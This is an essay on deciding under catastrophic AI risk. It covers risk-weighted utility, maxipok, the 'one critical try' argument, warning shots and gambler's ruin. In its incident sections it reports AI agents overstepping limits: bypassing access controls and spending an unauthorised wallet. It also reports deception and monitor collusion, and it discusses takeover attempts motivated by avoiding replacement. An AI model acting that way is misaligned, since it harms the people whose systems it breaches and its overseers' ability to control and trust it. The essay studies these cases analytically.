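Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's view that it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. The function p² gives the worse half three times the weight. A similar function at Buchak's limit, roughly p<sup>2.6</sup>, would weight a 90% chance of success as 76%. A 1% risk of extinction gets a weight of about 2% under p² and 2.6% under the function at the limit. Reasonable caution of this kind therefore multiplies the weight of a small risk by less than three, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a factor of three.

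### Maximin and the chance of an acceptable outcome

Maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is far more cautious and ignores probabilities. Samuelson noted that someone who followed maximin would refuse his bet no matter how many times he offered it, even though a long enough series of bets would almost certainly make money.

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok considers how likely a catastrophe is, but it treats all OK outcomes alike.

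The table applies four rules to a single launch, using utilities of 0 for extinction, 85 for life as it is now and 100 for flourishing. Each cell gives the score for launching, then the score for never launching.

| Rule | 10% risk from launching, none otherwise | 1% risk from launching, none otherwise | 10% risk from launching, 5% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 90 and 85: launch | 99 and 85: launch | 90 and 81: launch |
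| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | 81 and 85: refuse | 98 and 85: launch | 81 and 77: launch |
| Maximin | 0 and 85: refuse | 0 and 85: refuse | 0 and 0: no answer |
| Maxipok | 90% and 100%: refuse | 99% and 100%: refuse | 90% and 95%: refuse |

Under maximin, nobody should launch if only a launch could cause extinction, even if the risk is 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. But when extinction is also possible without a launch, for instance through nuclear war, the worst outcomes are equal and the rule gives no guidance. Some risk of extinction without a launch always exists, so maximin is useless for this decision unless its users ignore small risks or, like the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limit it to special cases.

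Maxipok gives an answer in all three cases, but the answer doesn't depend on how large the benefits of a launch might be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, uses a hypothetical world government to illustrate the problem. In its example, terrorists have a 1% chance of using biological weapons to kill everyone this century. The government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, yet maxipok favours accepting it.

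Samuelson made a similar criticism of the rule of picking whichever option will probably leave one better off. Anyone following it would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. They could also end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Maxipok avoids such circular preferences because it gives each option a single score, but it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

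Forethought argues that maxipok would be sound if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. The other rules would then lead to the same choice. If every option could lead only to extinction or to flourishing, maximising either expected utility or risk-weighted utility would mean choosing the option with the higher chance of flourishing. Attitudes to risk matter only when there is a tolerable middle option, such as life without superintelligence. Forethought doubts that futures divide so neatly. A permanent dictator, for example, could make society anything from terrible to excellent.

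It is also unclear whether life without superintelligence should count as an existential catastrophe. Someone with very high hopes for AI might say that a permanent ban would be one, because humanity would lose so much of its potential. Under maxipok, that person would give never launching a 0% chance of an OK outcome, and so would launch at almost any risk.

Of the four rules, all but maximin need a probability, and for AI the chooser may have only a range of probabilities. Suppose the risk of extinction from a launch lies somewhere between 1% and 50%. The philosopher Isaac Levi would first allow any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range. Launching is best at 1% and refusing at 50%, so both would pass. Among the options that pass, Levi favours those that keep the others available, and he uses maximin only to choose between any that remain.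 Waiting would do well under his second test because it keeps a later launch possible, which is much the same reason Arrow and Fisher preferred to leave the redwoods standing.

### Whether risk aversion favours survival

The rules so far have treated extinction as the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew argues that if some futures are worse, caution may not favour preventing extinction. A long human future could contain enormous happiness or enormous misery, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer extinction to that gamble. He illustrates this with two imaginary charities, one working to secure a long and happy future and one working for a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

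The table gives his figures, with value measured in years of extremely happy human life. The last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in units of 1 in 10 billion.

| Future | Value | Probability without a donation | Donation for a happy future | Donation for a quiet end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>13</sup> | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
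| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The donation meant to make the future long and happy also makes a long, miserable future slightly more likely, because it may lengthen the future without making it happy. An expected utility maximiser still supports the donation, because it adds three units of probability to the best future and only one to the worst.

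The result is different for anyone with the risk function p<sup>1.5</sup>. The best future is so unlikely that the three extra units count as only about 0.0045, while the one extra unit of misery counts as about 1.5. The quiet end therefore scores highest and the happy future lowest, both for this person and for anyone more cautious. This degree of caution isn't extreme. It would lead Sheila to accept a guaranteed 35 species in place of an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew doesn't claim that his case for extinction is definitive. Mogensen reads him as casting doubt on setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a decision theory and accepting whatever result follows.

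In the last column of the table, the quiet end lowers the probability of the miserable future by as much as that of the mediocre one, although the miserable future was already about a billion times less likely. An asteroid strike would instead lower the probability of each long future in proportion to how likely it was. If the donation worked like that, a donor with the risk function p<sup>1.5</sup> would count a gain of about 9 from making the miserable future less likely, but losses of about 9 and about 9,000 from making the happy and mediocre futures less likely. Even a very cautious person would then prefer survival. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore requires a way of ending humanity that is unusually good at preventing misery, and he gives no reason to expect one.

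Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that people worried about a miserable future can work against its causes directly, for example by resisting permanent totalitarianism. Whatever someone's attitude to risk, replacing a miserable future with a decent one is better than replacing it with extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be voluntary and painless. The realistic routes to it, such as war or a rush to build advanced AI, could leave survivors in a much worse world, and an AI might take power from humans without killing them.

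Pettigrew also argues, more ambitiously, that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that anyone making a choice that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a simpler explanation, that she shouldn't expose people to serious danger without their consent. Consent also explains why a surgeon may operate on a willing patient without knowing that patient's general attitude to risk.

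Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method can override the attitudes to risk it is supposed to respect. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and someone offers to toss a coin that will give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total will rise from 10 to 11 whichever way the coin lands, so Pettigrew's method counts the toss as an improvement. But if both people have the risk function p², each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes would require evaluating each person's prospects separately. Mogensen thinks this is impossible for future generations, because someone who may never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist.

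These replies weaken Pettigrew's argument considerably, but part of it survives. A cautious decision rule supports preventing extinction only when combined with some view about how likely and how bad the worst futures are in which humanity survives. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found that such a rule can undermine the case for waiting. In their example, two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, each worth 100, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, each worth −100. Someone with the risk function p² would rather end civilisation on a planet than take that gamble. Suppose she can end it on her own planet now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting her end it on both. Waiting keeps her current option and may add another, but it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for acting now.

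### What repetition changes

Suppose one person must decide at once for a hundred separate worlds, each facing the choice in the first column of the launch table: launch, with a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction, or keep life as it is now. If she maximises expected utility and adds up the utilities of the worlds, she launches in all hundred, just as she would in one, because launching has an expected utility of 90 per world and not launching has 85. If she feels that a single launch calls for more caution, either her figures understate how bad extinction is and she should correct them, or the feeling is a mistake.

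With the risk function p², the number of worlds does matter. She refuses a single launch, which scores 81, but accepts a hundred launches together, which score about 88 per world, because at least 80 of the worlds will almost certainly flourish. Whether a gamble deserves extra caution just because it is taken once therefore depends largely on whether Buchak is right to relax the independence axiom. People who keep the axiom can be just as cautious about extinction, but they have to justify that caution by how bad extinction would be.

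Even under Buchak's rule, the hundred launches average out only if their outcomes are independent. If all hundred worlds used the same AI design, they would flourish or die together, and the score would fall back to 81. Many copies of one AI system may likewise amount to a single bet, even if many companies and countries use them.

Most people who repeat a bet can also watch the results, change their approach and stop if things go badly, an advantage that none of these scores includes. Samuelson's colleague had to agree to all hundred tosses in advance, so he could not act on the early results. People also lose this advantage if a single failure can end the series, which is the problem behind gambler's ruin and the Kelly rule for sizing bets. AI developers can learn from their failures in the same way only if people can survive the early ones.

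## Whether humanity gets only one try at superintelligence

Engineers in most fields can learn from failures because enough people survive to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this will stop working for AI once it becomes superintelligent, because no one would survive the first serious failure. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which said researchers would have to succeed "on the first critical try". He thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

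### The argument and its premises

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to, and the time after. Their argument has five premises.

1. Developers must work out their alignment methods on systems too weak to take over, because only those are safe to test.
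2. The methods must then work on the first system, or group of systems, strong enough to take over.
3. The stronger systems differ from the weaker ones in ways that could make the methods fail.
4. If the methods fail, nobody will be left in a position to correct them.
5. A superintelligence would not give people a warning by making a clumsy attempt first.

If all five are true, humanity has to succeed without having run a full test, but it doesn't follow that humanity will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with robust tools and a theory that predicts well sometimes get things right the first time, as with some space probes. They think AI researchers have neither, and this further premise leads them to conclude that nobody should try.

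Much of the argument is true almost by definition, since a system that takes over leaves people no chance to try again. Critics mostly dispute how much stronger systems will differ from weaker ones and whether there will be a warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI that cannot yet seize power to letting a man called Bob play dictator in one town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the whole country. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power. But an AI dull enough to fall for the trick would differ from one that could really seize power, which would find or build its own opportunities and understand them in detail. Reading the AI's internal states might help, but researchers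 would still need a theory of how those states change as an AI grows more capable, and they could not have tested that theory beforehand either.

A theory can also pass many tests and then fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics had an enormous record of success, with a few anomalies such as a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. But anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. This example proves that success in one set of conditions doesn't guarantee success in another, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

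### Gradual progress

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, the journalist Clara Collier argues that the one-try claim depends on "fast takeoff", a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better. If progress is continuous, even if it is quick, she thinks people will have more than one shot. Barak agrees. He expects different skills to pass the human level at different times. He also expects many generations of Bob, who would start as an intern, go on to manage other Bobs and perhaps become mayor of a real town. He finds it very unlikely that every Bob would hide his intentions perfectly, while still making mistakes at other tasks, until the Bobs ran the world.

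Progress so far looks more like Barak's picture. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. The leading models of late 2026 can do research-level mathematics but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. MIRI's counterexample is Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is a narrow skill with a clear score, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could learn to gain control of a society. MIRI's better argument is that AI systems can redesign software, including their own, far faster than people can change themselves. Automating AI research could therefore bring the intermediate stage to a quick end, even if it has been long so far.

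Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a fast takeoff. A reply beneath Barak's post explains that it doesn't need one because, however smoothly AI improves, at some point people go from failures they can learn from to one where "failure kills the observer". That is correct, but it leaves out the systems in between. Suppose that five successive models would have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% chance of success if they tried to take over. None of them is clearly the first critical system. If the second model tried, people would stop it 19 times out of 20 and learn a great deal, but they would have run a 5% risk of losing everything. Learning the same lesson from the fourth model would carry a 60% risk. Gradual progress therefore gives people more than one try, as Collier says, but it doesn't make the later tries safe.

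In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review, Collier wrote that the crux was probably whether gradual progress implies more than one shot. She argued only that there is a pretty strong case that people might be fine, not that they definitely will be. That is enough to cast doubt on the claim in the book's title that everyone dies, but not enough to be reassuring.

### What weaker systems can teach

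Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He argued that researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might behave well only to deceive its testers. He also expected developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increased, so no alignment method would have to keep working through a single drastic increase. And he thought AI would greatly speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

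Christiano was more worried that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two never called early lessons useless, only insufficient. The dispute is then about how likely a fatal fault is to show itself in a weaker model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's alignment method has a fault that would be fatal in the first system able to take over. The company uses the method on ten generations of weaker models and sees no sign of trouble. If a faulty method has a chance d of revealing itself in each generation, the remaining probability of a fatal fault is

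0.3(1 − d)<sup>10</sup> / [0.3(1 − d)<sup>10</sup> + 0.7].

With d at 20%, ten clean generations cut the risk from 30% to about 4%. With d at 5%, the risk is still about 20%. If the fault cannot appear in weaker models, the risk stays at 30% however many the company tests. Someone who rates present life at 85 on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 100 (flourishing) should launch at a 4% risk and refuse at 20% or 30%. So two people who agree about the test results and the stakes can still disagree about the launch because they estimate d differently.

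d may be low for the faults that matter most. A commenter on Barak's post imagines that every scheming AI above some level of ability X can reliably hide its aims, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The schemers they caught might also differ from the ones they missed. Barak expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation of AI to the next, so that people would notice it in time.

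Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is also wary of relying on tests of weaker models. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Sparrow was trained mainly to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When DeepMind also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist verse. Irving expects a similar but larger "phase shift" when AI passes from human level to superintelligence, since all of today's data comes from before that transition. He accepts that better models may generalise better. Sparrow's fault was also easy to see and did little harm, while a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

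Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that good behaviour can carry over to quite different situations, but also that a good test score can mean very little. After older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. These findings don't show whether good behaviour would carry over from a weak system to one with a real chance of taking control.

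Jack Lindsey was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models. He said alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a reason not to trust today's methods with a superintelligence. In a way it also supports Christiano, because researchers found the weakness in models that could not kill anyone.

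### Nineteen incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosures give some idea of how readily faults are discovered. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, though it had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

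These are the kind of visible, instructive failures that Barak expects, and OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access during training and testing and by extending its monitoring. But most of the incidents happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It found out about the June cryptocurrency payment in September. Such a delay is tolerable for a theft of hospital statistics, but not for an attempt to take control of the world.

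The automated grader in the hospital case, itself an AI model, accepted some of the offending answers. Grading of this kind can teach a model to cheat, and Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that it contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Detection may also be getting harder. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If that continues, d will fall as models become more capable, and a clean record will be weaker evidence of safety.

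A separate catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Like OpenAI's list, it contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from either. None of these agents had a realistic chance of taking over, so their behaviour is evidence about the faults that weak systems reveal, not about what a strong system would do with such a chance.

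### Systems that check one another

People may not have to face a single superintelligence alone, because several AI systems could police one another. Irving illustrates the idea with Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader could decide when the Senate voted. Johnson watched senators leave the chamber and called the vote when those who remained favoured his side. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick and had the rule changed. Irving hopes developers can design a better game than the Senate's, in which capable AI systems expose each other's cheating.

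The benefit of using several monitors depends on whether they fail independently. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous acts and their mistakes are independent, one dangerous act in a thousand gets past all three. If they are copies of one model and miss the same acts, one in ten does. The share could be even higher if the monitors help the system they are supposed to watch.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the scheme itself would get only one try. Developers could test it with weak systems, but would not know whether stronger ones would keep policing each other once they could win by cooperating. There are already some bad signs. During the Hugging Face incident, agents that should have worked separately shared discoveries and took up one another's goals. On 6 October, according to Forlini, a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. But nobody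 had designed these agents as rivals, so this is weak evidence against a system designed that way. Good checks could make the first critical try much more likely to succeed, but would not allow a second try if it failed.

### Warning shots

In this debate, a warning shot is an AI accident bad enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would never provide one, because a system able to defeat humanity would not try and fail. The accident would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might then draw the wrong lesson. For instance, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

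The argument that humanity gets only one try is weakest for AIs of intermediate capability. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a model that had other goals, since it would have no chance after that. If it cared only that some AI like itself took over, it would do better to wait for a stronger successor. So whether people get a warning from a failed attempt depends partly on whether successive models would have the same goals, which nobody knows.

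People must also make good use of a warning. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say this was because the engineers understood every part of a spacecraft that very nearly worked. They say AI companies, by contrast, just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. They also cite COVID-19, which did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. The pandemic also lowered Christiano's confidence that humanity would rise to a new challenge.

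The break-in of July 2026 tested this pessimism. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and reports that the company quarantined the model most responsible, delayed some training runs and tightened its safeguards. OpenAI also investigated the causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test the agents were taking, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and earlier training had reinforced some forms of cheating. This is a better diagnosis than Yudkowsky and Soares led readers to expect, though it explains the conditions for the behaviour more than what happened inside the model.

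The rest of the response was less impressive. One OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what it meant. In September the company said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The warning shot led to repairs and some delay, but the company kept building more capable models.

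Some philosophers think an accident is the most likely route to a ban on dangerous AI. Kate Vredenburgh finds this view in work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, and discusses it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She points out that the accident would have to be severe enough to bring about a ban without itself being an existential threat. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. She concludes that if regulators refuse to do that, survival by this route is largely a matter of luck.

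### Acting before the answers arrive

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to determine whether this happens. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and wants to pause AI development now rather than wait for a clearer warning.

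According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts and coordinating with other agents. Companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. That makes the capability more plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI would want to use it, so it can't by itself support a figure like 50%.

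If, as Irving expects, the main disputes will stay open until it is too late, a pause might seem to produce no new knowledge, and waiting without learning can be worse than acting now. In his interview with Reed, Irving answers that researchers can learn without training ever more capable models. His new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to reproduce the problems that arise when an AI surpasses its supervisors. Even proof that a popular method faces a fundamental obstacle would be useful, since companies could abandon it. The case for a pause is much stronger if this research can succeed, because otherwise a pause might only postpone the same gamble.

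### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

A first critical try requires a moment when some AI system, or a group acting together, could seize control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the danger of such an abrupt catastrophe decisive risk, and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which widespread use of AI slowly weakens the institutions people depend on until some shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares decisive risk to nuclear war, which a few people could start on purpose, and accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no bank sets out to cause. Over decades, banks hold less and less cash in reserve and borrow from each other when they run short, so nothing seems wrong. Then reserves fall below a critical level and a single shock spreads through all the banks.

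The one-try argument doesn't fit accumulative risk, because no particular system is the first that could take over and no date separates the safe tests from the real one. People have thousands of chances to change course, but they may see no reason to, because each new use of AI looks harmless. Barak fears something similar even for misaligned AI, where people could explain away one failure after another until humanity had had "many shots and missed them all".

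Accidents are a poor warning of this danger, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to 30 units, the worst shocks measure 10, and growing dependence on AI reduces what it can absorb by 2 units a year. For ten years it survives every shock. In the eleventh year it can absorb only 8, and the next shock of 10 breaks it. Vredenburgh therefore recommends measuring resilience directly, as central banks do when they calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden loss. Such a stress test can be repeated every year, and a bad result kills nobody. She adds that researchers have yet to develop good tests of this kind for AI and society.

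Accumulative risk can also bring a decisive catastrophe closer. How capable an AI must be to take over depends on how much control people have already given it. An AI that could not defeat a society with skilled human workers and independent backup systems might defeat one that relied on AI to run its power grid and army. The first critical try could then arrive without any new model, because people had given an existing one more to control.

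## Gambler's ruin and small risks that add up

Companies will probably release many AI models before one is superintelligent, and each release may carry a small risk of catastrophe. A risk that looks acceptable once can become very large if people take it repeatedly. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the 1650s, when they asked how likely a gambler is to lose all his money.

### Going broke in a favourable game

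Blaise Pascal posed the gambler's ruin problem in a letter to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a version of it the next year. Two players start with 12 points each and roll three dice. A total of 11 moves a point from the second player to the first, a total of 14 moves a point the other way, and whoever runs out of points loses. An 11 comes up nine times for every five 14s, so the first player wins more than 99.9% of the time.

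Those two players start with equal reserves, but a gambler usually has far less money than the casino. Suppose he bets one unit at a time, wins each bet with probability p, loses it with probability q = 1 − p, and stops only if he goes broke. Let s be the probability that he will at some point have one unit less than he has now. This can happen in two ways. He may lose the next bet, which has probability q. Or he may win it, which has probability p, and later fall by two units. A fall of two units is a fall of one followed by another fall of one, so it has probability s × s. Therefore

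s = q + ps².

This equation has two solutions, s = 1 and s = q/p. If the odds favour the gambler, s cannot be 1, because he would then be certain to fall by one unit, then another, and so on for ever, even though he gains money on average. So s is q/p, and the probability that a gambler with i units ever goes broke is (q/p)<sup>i</sup>. In a fair or unfavourable game, s is 1, and he will eventually go broke however much he starts with, provided the casino never runs out of money.

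With a 51% chance of winning each bet, q/p is about 0.96. A player with 10 units then has a 67% chance of going broke, while a player with 100 units has about a 2% chance. Both play the same favourable game, but the second can survive a much longer run of bad luck. Most of the first player's danger comes early, because if he ever reaches 100 units, his risk from then on is also only about 2%.

### Betting everything and betting a fraction

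The result is very different for someone who stakes all his money on every bet. With a 51% chance of doubling it each time, his expected wealth rises by 2% per round and is up 22% after ten rounds. But he has money left only if he wins all ten bets. The chance of that is about 1 in 840, and the entire expected value comes from that one case, in which he ends up with 1,024 times his original stake. As the number of rounds increases, his expected wealth grows without limit, while his chance of going broke approaches 100%.

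Someone who cared only about expected wealth would still stake everything each time. The long-run argument for expected value doesn't apply to him, because it covers only bets whose size doesn't depend on earlier results, and a single loss would leave him with nothing to bet.

The usual advice for such a gambler comes from J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives information about the results of bets over a communication channel, and worked out how fast his money could grow. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that makes the expected logarithm of wealth as large as possible. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake, this means choosing the fraction f that maximises

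p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

For even-money bets, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction f = p − q of the gambler's wealth each time, where p and q are his chances of winning and losing. If he has a 51% chance of winning, he stakes 2%, and his money typically doubles about every 3,500 bets. If he stakes more than about 4% each time, his money typically shrinks, even though every bet is in his favour. Since the Kelly rule never stakes everything on a bet that could lose, a gambler who follows it and can divide his money as finely as he likes may become very poor but never goes broke.

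### Averages over time and averages over players

Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, has used similar arithmetic to build a general theory of decisions. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) imagine a player who starts with $1 and repeatedly tosses a coin. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

The average wealth of a very large number of players grows by 5% per toss, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, the average over all possible players is about $131, while the typical player has half a cent. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

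Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its average over time approaches its average over many players. Changes in wealth are ergodic when a player repeats a bet of fixed size, but not when the bet scales with his wealth. They argue that a person cannot share winnings with luckier versions of himself, so he should maximise the growth of his wealth over time. In the coin game, that means staking only a quarter of his money on each toss, the same fraction the Kelly rule gives. His wealth would then typically grow by 0.6% per toss.

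The main criticism of Peters's approach is that it is only a special case of expected utility. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), written in its defence, agrees that the two theories give identical advice if the utility function matches the way wealth grows. For bets that multiply wealth, the matching function is the logarithm, but some people are more averse to risk than a logarithmic function implies. Suppose a stock fund has an expected return six percentage points above the safe interest rate and a volatility of 20%. By the formulas in Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), someone maximising long-run growth would borrow money to put 150% of their wealth in the fund. An investor with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3 would put in 50%, and it is hard to see why that would be a mistake.

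Toda admits that this objection won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility. His own, harsher complaint is that Peters's theory makes too few testable predictions. That matters for economics, but neither side disputes what the coin game shows, which is that a gamble can be favourable on average and still leave each player almost certain to lose.

The theory is less useful for a bet on human survival. Peters and Gell-Mann say that they did not develop their methods for a coin toss after which the player dies. A risky AI launch falls between that toss and a repeated bet, since further bets are possible only if the launch goes well. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who counted extinction as zero wealth and applied the Kelly rule would refuse even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of it. If every option carried some chance of extinction, the rule could not rank them.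 Maximin has the same two faults.

### How far the analogy goes

Extinction would be permanent for humanity, just as ruin is for a gambler who has nothing left to bet. Like a gambler who stakes everything each time, a civilisation could accept one AI launch after another because each raised the expected value of the future, while its chance of survival steadily fell.

A gambler can protect himself by betting only part of his money, but AI developers can't risk only part of humanity's survival. They can try to make the bad outcome less likely, or they can launch less often. The Kelly rule is therefore a poor guide to launches, although its warning against making favourable bets too large still applies.

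Humanity also could not start again after losing everything, whereas a bankrupt gambler can get a job, save some money and return to the casino. Even if he never returns, other gamblers keep playing, so the casino can usefully average over all of them. Humanity is the only known civilisation, so an average over many imaginary ones is of little use to it.

It is less clear whether success would make humanity safer. The gambler with small bets can escape ruin because his winnings build up a reserve, which is why a third of players who start with 10 units never go broke. AI might protect people in a similar way if each generation of models helped them align the next or defend against it. But a successful model might also make society more dependent on AI and so more vulnerable. If success has no effect either way, people who have survived 50 launches face the same danger from the next one as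 they did from the first.

The series of risky launches might also end. A well-aligned superintelligence could perhaps stop anyone from building a dangerous one, in which case humanity would need good luck only until then. People could also decide to stop. The gambler is certain to be ruined only if he plays forever, so the number of risky launches matters a great deal.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

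Suppose each release has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving one release is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The cumulative risk from a few small risks is close to their sum. Ten releases that each have a 2% chance of ending civilisation carry a cumulative risk of 18%, slightly less than 20% because civilisation can only end once. The cumulative risk passes 50% at the 35th release. If the risk per release is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 6,930 releases to pass 50%.

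Häggström uses the 2% figure to warn against judging each AI model separately. If Altman accepted a 2% chance of destroying the world for GPT-5, he would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and other companies could apply the same limit to new versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström points out that after a few dozen releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the 2% figure as his own limit for continued AI development as a whole, so applying it to each model is a far looser standard than his.

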